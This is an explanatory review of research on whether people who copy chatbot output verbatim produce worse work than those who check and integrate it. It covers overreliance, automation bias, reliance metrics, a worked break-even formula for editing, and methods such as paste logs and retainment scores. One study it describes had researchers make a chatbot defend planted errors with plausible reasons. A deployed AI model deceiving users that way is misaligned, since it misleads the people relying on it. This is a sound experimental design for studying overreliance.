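# Copying or Integrating Chatbot Output: Effects on the Quality of Work

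## What copying, integrating and overreliance mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers a request with text that looks finished. Some people copy this text and submit it as it stands, while others integrate it by checking it, rewording it and combining it with what they know. Researchers have asked whether people who copy produce worse work than people who integrate, and their findings conflict. Part of the disagreement arises because studies often use "reliance" and "quality" to describe quite different measurements.

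In a hypothetical example, three employees ask a chatbot to draft a 500-word memo on whether a town library should open on Sundays and, for simplicity, all get the same draft. It reads well and its arguments are sensible, but its figure for the extra staffing cost is a third too low. Ana pastes the draft into an email and sends it. Ben pastes it too, then changes the opening, shortens two sentences and replaces a few words. Carla keeps the outline and two of the arguments, corrects the staffing cost after checking the library's accounts, cuts a paragraph that does not apply to the town, and adds last year's visitor numbers.

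*Verbatim copying* means submitting chatbot text unchanged or almost unchanged. Ana did this, and so did Ben if his changes were slight enough. *Integration* means checking, rewording or selecting from chatbot text and combining it with one's own knowledge or sources, as Carla did. No sharp line separates the two, so some researchers use a scale, such as retainment, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a submitted answer matches the chatbot's.

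Reliance involves more than how much chatbot text remains in the finished work. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) distinguishes students by who controls the ideas in their writing and how critically they examine chatbot text before including it. It treats the amount of use as a separate question. Carla, for example, may use a chatbot every day and still decide for herself what to argue in her memos.

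*Reliance* is the observable act of using the chatbot's output, whereas trust is an attitude. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Overreliance* means accepting output that is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. All three employees relied on the chatbot's output, and Ana and Ben overrelied on it for the staffing cost, though not for the sound parts of the draft.

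### Copying without overreliance, and overreliance without copying

Ben's memo shows why copying and overreliance need separate names. He edited the text but still passed on the error. If the draft had been correct, Ana could have checked every line, found nothing to change and pasted it whole, which would have been verbatim copying without overreliance.

People who edit AI suggestions may even scrutinize them less. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with AI suggestions on the screen, many participants saw a suggestion as a template they could modify, which appeared to make them readier to accept it. Some accepted any suggestion that did not contradict what they already meant to write. The evidence is qualitative and concerns why people accepted text, not how many mistakes they let through.

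Liu and colleagues counted mistakes after giving 77 participants a chatbot with *planted errors*, which researchers put into the answers to see whether people pass them on. In a trip-planning task, participants who pasted more often without editing tended to leave more of these errors in their work. But in a quiz about survival equipment, one pattern among heavily overreliant participants was to pause, question the chatbot, and then adopt its false ranking anyway. This pattern is based on a group of nine participants. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so asking it again gave participants no independent check.

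Similarity to a chatbot's wording does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story with and without an AI suggestion. On average, responses written with a suggestion were closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, even though participants mostly said they used it for direction rather than phrases. Welzel and Vincent call this "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases of demonstrated harm. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so the overlap they measured was unlikely to be overreliance in the sense of accepting something false.

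### Where the worry comes from

Concern about overreliance is older than chatbots. It began with *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, traces the idea to studies in aviation and healthcare. The psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite visible evidence against it.

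*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments could not. Those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith is a poor explanation for the errors. Chatbots present the same trade-off, since an aid that is usually right can raise average performance and still lead people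 into mistakes that they would not have made alone.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias.

Other research looked at AI advice on questions with a small set of answers, such as whether a borrower will default. Typically a person answers, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Because the right answer is known, researchers can count how often people switch and check whether they were right to. They still disagree about what to call the behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe three schemes. The traditional one compares the advice with the final answer. The "appropriateness" scheme leaves out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, since agreement may then be coincidence. The "dominance" scheme is based on whether the AI's influence helped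 or harmed.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

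A person who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one has relied appropriately under one scheme and "over-relied" under another. Readers can easily draw wrong conclusions if they compare studies by their main terms.

Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that these definitions classify a decision by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, but whenever the AI errs, deferring counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when one would expect the AI to do better than the person. For chatbots, this means that a single copied error does not prove that copying is a bad policy.

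Judging well when to rely on an AI doesn't guarantee good work either. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right, so they all rely on it equally well. With the AI, a user who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while a user who is right half the time alone reaches only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

### When the advice became a page of text

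People can accept some parts of a chatbot's memo and reject others, which they can't do with a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) notes that a student who writes with a chatbot gets no single recommendation to accept or reject, and no clear signal that the text is correct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people can take a chatbot's topic and doubt its facts, or agree with its argument and ignore its recommendation. Over a long exchange, the chatbot can also influence how they frame a problem, which makes it hard to tell where an idea came from.

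Pasting also changed the effort involved. In the flight simulator, people pressed a button whether they obeyed the aid or overruled it. Ana could accept 500 words in a second, while Carla had to open the accounts.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three ways to measure reliance better. The first is to record how much of the output a person adopts, rather than only whether they accept or reject it. The second is to track other signs, such as whether people click through to sources and how confident they are in their final answer. The third is to look at outcomes, and to count it as overreliance when someone relied on the chatbot and did not achieve what they wanted. That definition suits questions with no right answer, such as personal advice, but it fits badly here. It would count a writer who spoiled a correct draft with clumsy changes as overreliant, although the fault lay in the editing.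 The narrower definition, accepting output that is wrong, distinguishes overreliance from poor editing.

### What counts as quality

*Finished-work quality* is the grade or the correctness of what the person and the chatbot produced together. The two can differ, so the result depends partly on which one is measured. A manager who marks the library memo for clarity and structure may give Ana a high score without noticing the staffing cost. An accountant who checks the figures would rank Carla first. In an experiment with management consultants, those who kept more of the chatbot's text got higher scores on a task that the model did well.

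Originality is a further complication because it can only be judged by comparing memos. If thirty towns ask the same chatbot about Sunday opening, each may get a decent memo, but all thirty may contain the same ideas. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which writers with AI help produced less varied ideas and drifted towards similar phrases, even after they lost access to the AI. Timing may matter too. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), an essay experiment, participants who began without the chatbot produced notably more unique arguments when they had enough time than when they were rushed, but those who had it from the start did not. Very few participants pasted text directly, although between 64% and 94% of those with chatbot access, depending on the condition, wrote essays that overlapped with its output.

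An *unassisted test* is a later task done without the chatbot, and it measures what the person learned or kept. An early warning comes from medicine, though it doesn't involve chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a study of doctors who had routinely used an AI aid during colonoscopy. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths at a rate of 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before the aid was introduced. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have changed in between. The result is still a reason not to judge lasting skill by the quality of assisted work. Ana could get the best mark in the office for her memo and still learn nothing about library budgets from writing it.

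### Compared with what?

Whether work is "worse" also depends on what it is compared with. It can be compared with what the same person would produce alone, or with the *AI-alone baseline*, the score the chatbot's output would get with no human changes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where the person and AI together beat the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where they beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

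The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about whether AI helps. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. Only 171 of the results allowed that stricter comparison, and results varied widely between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. Their earlier analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

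A trial that Sánchez reviews illustrates the gap. Physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians with access to it did not do clearly better than unaided physicians and scored 16 points below the AI-alone baseline. The scores do not show what the physicians did with the output. They may have dismissed good suggestions, or asked poorer questions than the researchers who ran the model by itself.

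Neither comparison isolates the effect of copying, because both group together everyone who had the chatbot. To isolate it, a study has to compare different ways of using the same output, ideally by giving people the same draft and randomly assigning them either to only paste it or to check and rebuild it. When people choose for themselves, those who check may also know more, have more time or care more about the result. Carla, for example, knew the accounts well, and her memo might have been the best of the three without any chatbot.

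Ana changed nothing, so her memo would score the same as the chatbot's draft, which is the AI-alone baseline. Comparing Ben's and Carla's memos with that baseline would show whether their changes raised or lowered the score.

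## When editing a chatbot's answer should help or hurt

Editing a chatbot's drafts can raise or lower their scores, depending on how often the drafts were already right and how good the editor is. A short formula, with invented numbers, illustrates how these two factors interact.

Treat the draft as a list of claims, each of them right or wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a claim from the chatbot is right. Let *d* be the chance that the editor catches a wrong claim and fixes it, and *b* the chance that the editor spoils a right one. Someone who copies is right with probability *p*. After editing, a claim is right either because it was right and survived, or because it was wrong and the editor fixed it:

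accuracy after editing = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)d

Subtracting *p* leaves the gain from editing, (1 − p)d − pb, which is the errors fixed minus the damage done. The gain is zero when (1 − p)d = pb, and solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

p = d / (d + b)

Editing helps when the chatbot's accuracy is below the break-even point and hurts when it is above. For an editor who fixes 30% of wrong claims (d = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), that point is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

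| Chatbot's accuracy (p) | Errors fixed per 100 claims | Right claims spoiled per 100 claims | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.87 |

An editor who improves a weak chatbot's answers can make a strong chatbot's answers worse, because the strong chatbot leaves few errors to fix and many right claims to spoil. When 95% of the chatbot's claims are right (p = 0.95), editing raises accuracy only if the editor is more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong claim as to spoil a right one. An editor who fixed every error but spoiled one right claim in ten would lower accuracy from 0.95 to 0.905.

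In the library example, Ben changed only the wording, so his *d* and *b* for the facts were both zero and his memo was exactly as accurate as Ana's. Carla looked up the staffing cost in the accounts, which made her likely to fix it if it was wrong and unlikely to introduce an error if it was right.

An experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gives rough counterparts to *d* and *b*. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice right about half the time. Among participants who saw no added warning and whose first answer differed from the advice, 66% followed it when it was right, which puts *b* at 0.34, and 44% resisted it when it was wrong. But *d* must be lower than 0.44, because some of those who resisted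 kept a wrong answer. Even at 0.44, the break-even point would be only about 0.56. Across all groups, participants ended with 46.1% of answers right, compared with about 50% if they had always copied the advice and 62.1% if they had always chosen the better of their first answer and the advice.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't include the time spent checking. At p = 0.6, the editor in the example gains six correct claims per hundred, which may or may not be worth that time.

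The formula also scores only the claims already in the draft. It does not count the benefit of adding Carla's visitor numbers, which the chatbot could not have supplied unless someone had given it the figures, or of cutting the paragraph that did not apply to the town. Either change could matter more to the memo's readers than a few points of accuracy.

Counting correct claims also leaves out originality. An editor who makes a memo less like other towns' memos may improve it in a way the count doesn't measure. Most research on overreliance has the same gap because, as Welzel and Vincent point out, it has mainly used decisions with a right or wrong answer.

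In some work, a single error ruins the whole thing, such as an invented case in a legal filing. If a document makes 20 claims, each independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If the example editor lowers accuracy to 87%, that chance falls to about 6%.

If a wrong figure left in the draft does ten times as much harm as a claim the editor spoils, editing is still worthwhile at p = 0.95, because fixing 1.5 errors prevents 15 units of harm while the edits cause 9.5. The break-even point rises to about 0.97. This is a reason to check the figures in a budget even when the chatbot is very good, and to leave sound prose alone.

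Finally, the formula treats *d* as independent of *p*, but the two may be related. As chatbots improve, the obvious mistakes probably disappear first, and the ones that remain may be harder to catch.

### Why people skip the check

People also choose how carefully to check an AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often the result of this choice rather than an unavoidable bias. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking the answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they stand to gain from getting it right. They check when checking takes little effort relative to its benefit, and otherwise accept the answer.

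They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions on the largest, which took the most work to solve alone. Describing the route in words did not have this effect, since participants had to trace each step themselves.

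People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. When the drawn route turned blue after passing through a wall, a group of 15 people accepted no wrong suggestions. That group is very small, but the result fits the account, since people could check the answer at a glance.

Mazes make the idea look somewhat stronger than it is, because a wrong route visibly crosses a wall. Carla had to open the accounts to tell a wrong staffing cost from a right one. Still, the idea explains why a person may check one part of a draft and paste another. It also implies that people will check less as chatbots improve, if they weigh their time sensibly. As *p* rises, each check takes as long as before but is less likely to turn up an error. A larger share of the remaining errors will then get through, even though average accuracy can still go up.

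### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, from *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction. A person who works with an AI and does worse than the AI alone seems to be relying on it too little, yet researchers often find that such people lost points by accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

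Their framework looks at cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and compares the person's actual score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer.
- The *benchmark* is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could expect from the same information.
- The third score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who picks the best questions on which to do so.

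The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the third score, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the third score and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining the person's and the AI's judgments could add.

Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions. The chatbot is right on 60 of them and the person on the other 40. Someone who always followed the chatbot would score 60, which is the baseline. If the available information is enough to tell who is right every time, the benchmark is 100. The person actually follows the chatbot on 70 questions. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 70 times would score 90, by accepting all 60 of its right answers and only 10 of its wrong ones. The person accepts 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and is right on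 15 of the 30 questions where they overrule it, for a score of 60.

The reliance loss is 10 points and the discrimination loss is 30, or 25% and 75% of the possible gain. The person did no better than if they had copied every answer. They fixed 15 of 40 wrong answers (d = 0.375) and spoiled 15 of 60 right ones (b = 0.25), so the break-even point is 0.6, exactly the chatbot's accuracy on these questions. Telling this person to trust the chatbot less could recover 10 points at most. To recover the other 30, they would need a better sense of which answers to doubt.

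Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, none of which involved a modern chatbot. In one, people answered LSAT questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering their judgments. The third asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Having them answer before seeing the AI's prediction reduced the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly increased the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

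The framework assumes a choice between two complete answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a memo that someone can accept in parts, but the distinction still holds. Two editors may keep the same share of a chatbot's text, and one may produce much better work by replacing the parts that were wrong.

### What averages over many experiments show

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

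That shortfall is an average of two opposite results. The combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these results roughly fit the break-even formula, under which human changes help when the AI is weak relative to the person and hurt when it is strong.

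In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, but people working with it beat that score on only one. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than if they had copied its answers. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference had to come from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, though they did not test this directly.

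The kind of task mattered too. Combinations did worse by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, but better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results concerned creation, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Writing with a chatbot is a creation task, so the discouraging overall average may be a poor guide to it.

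In their 2026 synthesis on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual experiments explained the larger shortfall of 0.35. When they left out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments, the shortfall fell to 0.20. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that fixed such a split in advance. The newer comparison is exploratory, and studies that split the work may differ in other ways, so it does not establish that the split caused the improvement. The result fits the formula, because someone who leaves alone the parts the AI does well has fewer chances to make them worse.

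None of these averages measures *d* and *b* separately. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) notes that research has largely measured the net effect of working with AI. A net gain of zero could mean that people changed nothing, or that they fixed many errors and introduced as many new ones.

### How often current chatbots are wrong

The value of *p* varies with the chatbot and the question. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, covers factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At the start of November 2026, the most accurate model on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly.

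Models differ far more in whether they guess or decline to answer when they lack the correct answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, before revising the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the model before it.

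These rates are the share of the questions a chatbot fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining, not the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose two chatbots each get 60 questions out of 100 right, and neither gives partial answers. With a hallucination rate of 4%, the first gives 1.6 wrong answers and declines the rest, so 97% of the answers a user sees are right. With a rate of 51%, the second gives about 20 wrong answers, so only 75% are right. For the editor in the worked example, the second chatbot is at the break-even point, while the first is so far above it that most changes would do harm.

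Everyday requests are probably easier than this test, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy for current models. Accuracy also varies by subject, and where knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model for the particular use. Accuracy can vary just as much within a single draft. In the library memo, the general arguments for Sunday opening were likely to be sound whichever chatbot wrote them. The staffing cost was the claim most worth checking, because it depended on the town's accounts, which the chatbot had not seen.

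## How studies measure copying and integration

Researchers can't directly observe a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot, so they infer how the person used its output from what they can record, such as pasted words, sentences similar to the chatbot's, or chatbot mistakes that remain in the finished work. Each of these measures misclassifies some people, so a study that counts pasted words may classify the same writers differently from one that counts mistakes.

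### Paste and keystroke logs

The most direct method is to record text as it enters a document. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025) gave 70 students an essay question from the ACT, an American college admission test, and an editor with ChatGPT in a neighbouring tab. The editor logged every insertion, deletion, copy, cut and paste. From the log, the researchers counted the words each student typed, the words pasted from ChatGPT, and how many of each remained at the end. They found that ten students typed nothing of their own.

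These counts can understate or overstate how much of an essay came from ChatGPT. Students may type rephrased ChatGPT text, and Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that their log cannot distinguish it from the students' own writing. The counts can also credit ChatGPT with words the student wrote, because students who mostly asked for proofreading or revision often replaced their own text with ChatGPT's corrected version. If a student wrote a whole essay, had ChatGPT fix the commas and pasted it back, every word would count as ChatGPT's.

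CoAuthor, a public dataset, provides a more exact record. It logs 1,447 sessions in which 63 writers composed stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and it labels every insertion as the writer's or the model's. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed the sessions and tracked each character to the end of the session. Writers deleted 7.2% of the model's characters and 9.6% of their own.

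A high survival rate could reflect either uncritical acceptance of the model's text or careful selection. The suggestions were short, writers chose which ones to accept, and they typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting one. A writer who rejects four suggestions and keeps the fifth unchanged has a survival rate of 100%, though they may have judged all five carefully. Of the code suggestions that programmers accepted in another dataset, only 13.7% remained fully intact. Programmers may have to revise more because broken code fails visibly, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to establish the reason.

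Davalos and Zhang also tested whether timing alone could reveal wholesale pasting. No public dataset contained examples, so they simulated 400 sessions in which a writer pasted in at least 90% of the document in one to three pastes, then edited it lightly. Their classifier caught nearly all of these and wrongly flagged one of the 1,447 real sessions. The simulated sessions were easy to detect partly because the researchers had defined them by their large pastes. The classifier was much worse at distinguishing writers who used little AI text from those who used more.

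In real use, a large paste can also come from a draft written in another program or from a teacher's template. A check based only on timing would miss a person who retypes a chatbot's answer at a natural pace. Such a log would flag Ana, who pasted the whole library memo at once, but might miss someone who accepted the same memo sentence by sentence.

Studies can also give people a known text and record what they change. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 869 logs, with 236,033 edits, from researchers who revised scientific abstracts. People wrote 45 of the abstracts, and an AI wrote 45 counterparts. Because the starting text is fixed, every change is visible and edits to the human and AI abstracts can be compared, but the logs don't show why someone left a sentence alone. The team also dropped 22 sessions in which the editors appeared to have used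 AI.

Paste logs may become less useful as chatbots turn into agents that edit documents themselves. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) notes that several writing tools now offer such agents, so the author has nothing to paste. It also points out that labelling a passage "human" or "AI" doesn't show how rounds of proofreading and rewriting shaped it. Some text editors log each suggestion the writer accepts, and *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes one that uses this log to estimate the AI's share of the final draft. But the estimate doesn't show whether the writer checked a suggestion before accepting it.

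### Edit distance and retainment

If researchers have the chat log and the finished answer, they can compare the two without recording keystrokes. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, did this in an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants used GPT-4 to develop an idea for a new shoe, answering a series of questions. The researchers could not reliably match each answer to one chatbot response, so they compared it with every response in the session and kept the closest. They called the resulting score retainment:

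retainment = 1 − (edit distance between the answer and its closest response) / (length of the longer of the two texts)

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character, or swaps two neighbouring ones. On a similarity score based on this distance, 1 means that the texts are identical.

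Suppose the chatbot's paragraph about library staffing is 520 characters long, and Ben makes 65 edits without making it longer. His retainment score is 1 − 65/520 = 0.875. Among the consultants, the most common average score was about 0.87, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe as essentially copying and pasting.

But retainment gives every character the same weight. If Carla changes the staffing cost from 40,000 to 60,000 dollars and leaves the rest of the paragraph alone, she makes one edit and scores 0.998. By this measure she copied more than Ben, although she fixed the error and he left it in. The following hypothetical cases show how far the score can drift from what a person did:

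| What the person did | Edits | Longer text (characters) | Retainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded parts of a response | 65 | 520 | 0.875 |
| Corrected one digit | 1 | 520 | 0.998 |
| Pasted the last response after ten rounds of prompting | 0 | 520 | 1.000 |
| Joined two different 500-character responses, unchanged | 500 | 1,000 | 0.500 |
| Copied 300 characters from a 1,500-character response | 1,200 | 1,500 | 0.200 |

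In the last two cases the scores are low even though every character came from the chatbot. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that retainment undercounts answers assembled from several responses. A paraphrase also scores low, even if the writer checked none of the facts. Moving a paragraph lowers the score too, because the formula counts the move as many deletions and insertions.

High retainment scores are also ambiguous. A person who questions and corrects the chatbot for ten rounds, then pastes the result, has done much of the integration inside the chat. So has a person who writes a draft, asks the chatbot to polish it and submits the polished version. For this reason, Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn against treating high retainment as a failure of judgment. Consultants who had received a short training in prompting retained even more, which could mean they got better responses or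 trusted the chatbot more. The same uncertainty applies to the link between retainment and higher grades.

### Similarity in wording, meaning and tone

Character counts can also miss an AI's contribution when a writer keeps its idea but rewords it. *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing* (2026) uses edit distance to estimate how much typing an AI saves, but cautions that this measure may underestimate the AI's help when a writer expresses the same meaning in other words. Semantic similarity is meant to solve this problem. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and researchers compare the lists.

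Two people who answer the same question will often say similar things, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that the AI influenced the writer. Welzel and Vincent therefore scored every response against the same AI suggestion, including responses from writers who had never seen it. Those writers' scores provided a baseline for how similar the texts would be anyway.

Researchers recruited 54 people online and excluded seven who had used outside tools. The remaining 47 read "After Twenty Years", a short story by O. Henry in which Bob waits for an old friend, Jimmy, who has become a policeman. Each person then did two writing tasks, one with a suggestion and one without. The analytical task was to judge whether Bob was wise to wait, and its suggestion was a complete answer. The creative task was to retell the ending from Jimmy's point of view, and its suggestion was a bulleted outline with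 a proposed focus.

Welzel and Vincent used four measures:

- *Wording* is the number of different words the two texts share, divided by the number of different words in either.
- *Structure* compares words together with their part of speech, which is at best a rough guide to how a text is built.
- *Meaning* is semantic similarity.
- *Sentiment* compares whether the texts are positive, negative or neutral, based on their individual sentences.

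The table gives the average score without a suggestion, then with one. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value of 0.05 or less, meaning that if the suggestion had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large at most one time in twenty.

| Measure | Both tasks | Analytical task | Creative task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.093 → 0.108* | 0.104 → 0.128* | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.025 → 0.042* | 0.035 → 0.061* | 0.015 → 0.021 |
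| Meaning | 0.642 → 0.676 | 0.670 → 0.707 | 0.615 → 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 → 0.092* | 0.070 → 0.147* | 0.011 → 0.036* |

In the row for meaning, people who saw the suggestion scored 0.676 for similarity to it, but people who had not seen it scored 0.642, so a high score alone does not show heavy borrowing. The difference of 0.034 could easily be due to chance. The result for wording is also weak, with a p-value of exactly 0.050. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, and with 12 comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance. The sentiment result is the most reliable, and the only one that appears in both tasks.

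Most of the rise in similarity came from the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer. The creative task came with an outline, which has fewer sentences to reuse. But the two tasks also required different kinds of writing, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the suggestion. The outline may also have had an influence that these measures miss, because a writer can follow a five-point outline and share very few words with it. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had the creative task and 15 the analytical one, although measured similarity rose less in the creative task.

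Twenty-two of the 37 said the suggestion had given them direction, and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. Of all 47 participants, 28 thought they would have answered differently without the suggestion.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers these measures as they work. The writer pastes in any AI output they have consulted, and bars at the side of the screen rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less similar to it. Four university students tried the editor while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice and thinking aloud. One saw the bar jump after pasting some text, and another tried to lower the bars. A third concluded from the bars that they "could rely more" on the suggestion, and the fourth had expected the similarity in structure to be higher.

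Four people are too few to show whether the editor changes how people write, and the trial didn't measure the quality of their work. Giving writers a similarity score to lower is also risky, because the easiest way to lower it is to swap words, as Ben did, which leaves the errors in place. Welzel and Vincent themselves warn against tools that treat low similarity as good writing.

### Composite scores and the two meanings of "integration"

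Since each text measure has gaps, some researchers combine several. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, had 34 freelancers value a fictitious tyre company with ChatGPT's help, with up to ten hours to write a report. They divided the job into 116 small tasks and marked which of these each chat message concerned. Then they compared the chat with the report in three ways:

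- They measured semantic similarity between overlapping passages of 20, 50 and 100 words.
- They counted words that appeared both in ChatGPT's responses and in the report, leaving out very common ones.
- They counted matching numbers, leaving out those that could easily match by accident, such as 1 to 20 and years.

The numbers are useful in financial work because two people are much less likely to arrive independently at the same unusual figure than to use the same word. Lepine and colleagues merged the three measures using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation. The combined score captured 75.9% of it.

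This shows that the measures tend to rise and fall together, but not that they reflect how people used the chatbot. All three could be high because a freelancer copied ChatGPT's analysis, or because the freelancer gave ChatGPT figures from the company's accounts and both repeated them. A freelancer who checked every number in a good response and kept them all would get the same score as one who kept them all without checking.

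Lepine and colleagues use "integration" to mean the amount of ChatGPT content in the report, which is nearly the opposite of integration in the sense of checking, rewording and combining. Ana's memo would have the most integration of the three in their sense and none in the second. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* is closer to the second sense, since it contrasts a student who "selectively integrates" AI content after evaluating it with one who submits it with little or no evaluation. So if a study links more "integration" to better work, the link may actually be between more copying and better work.

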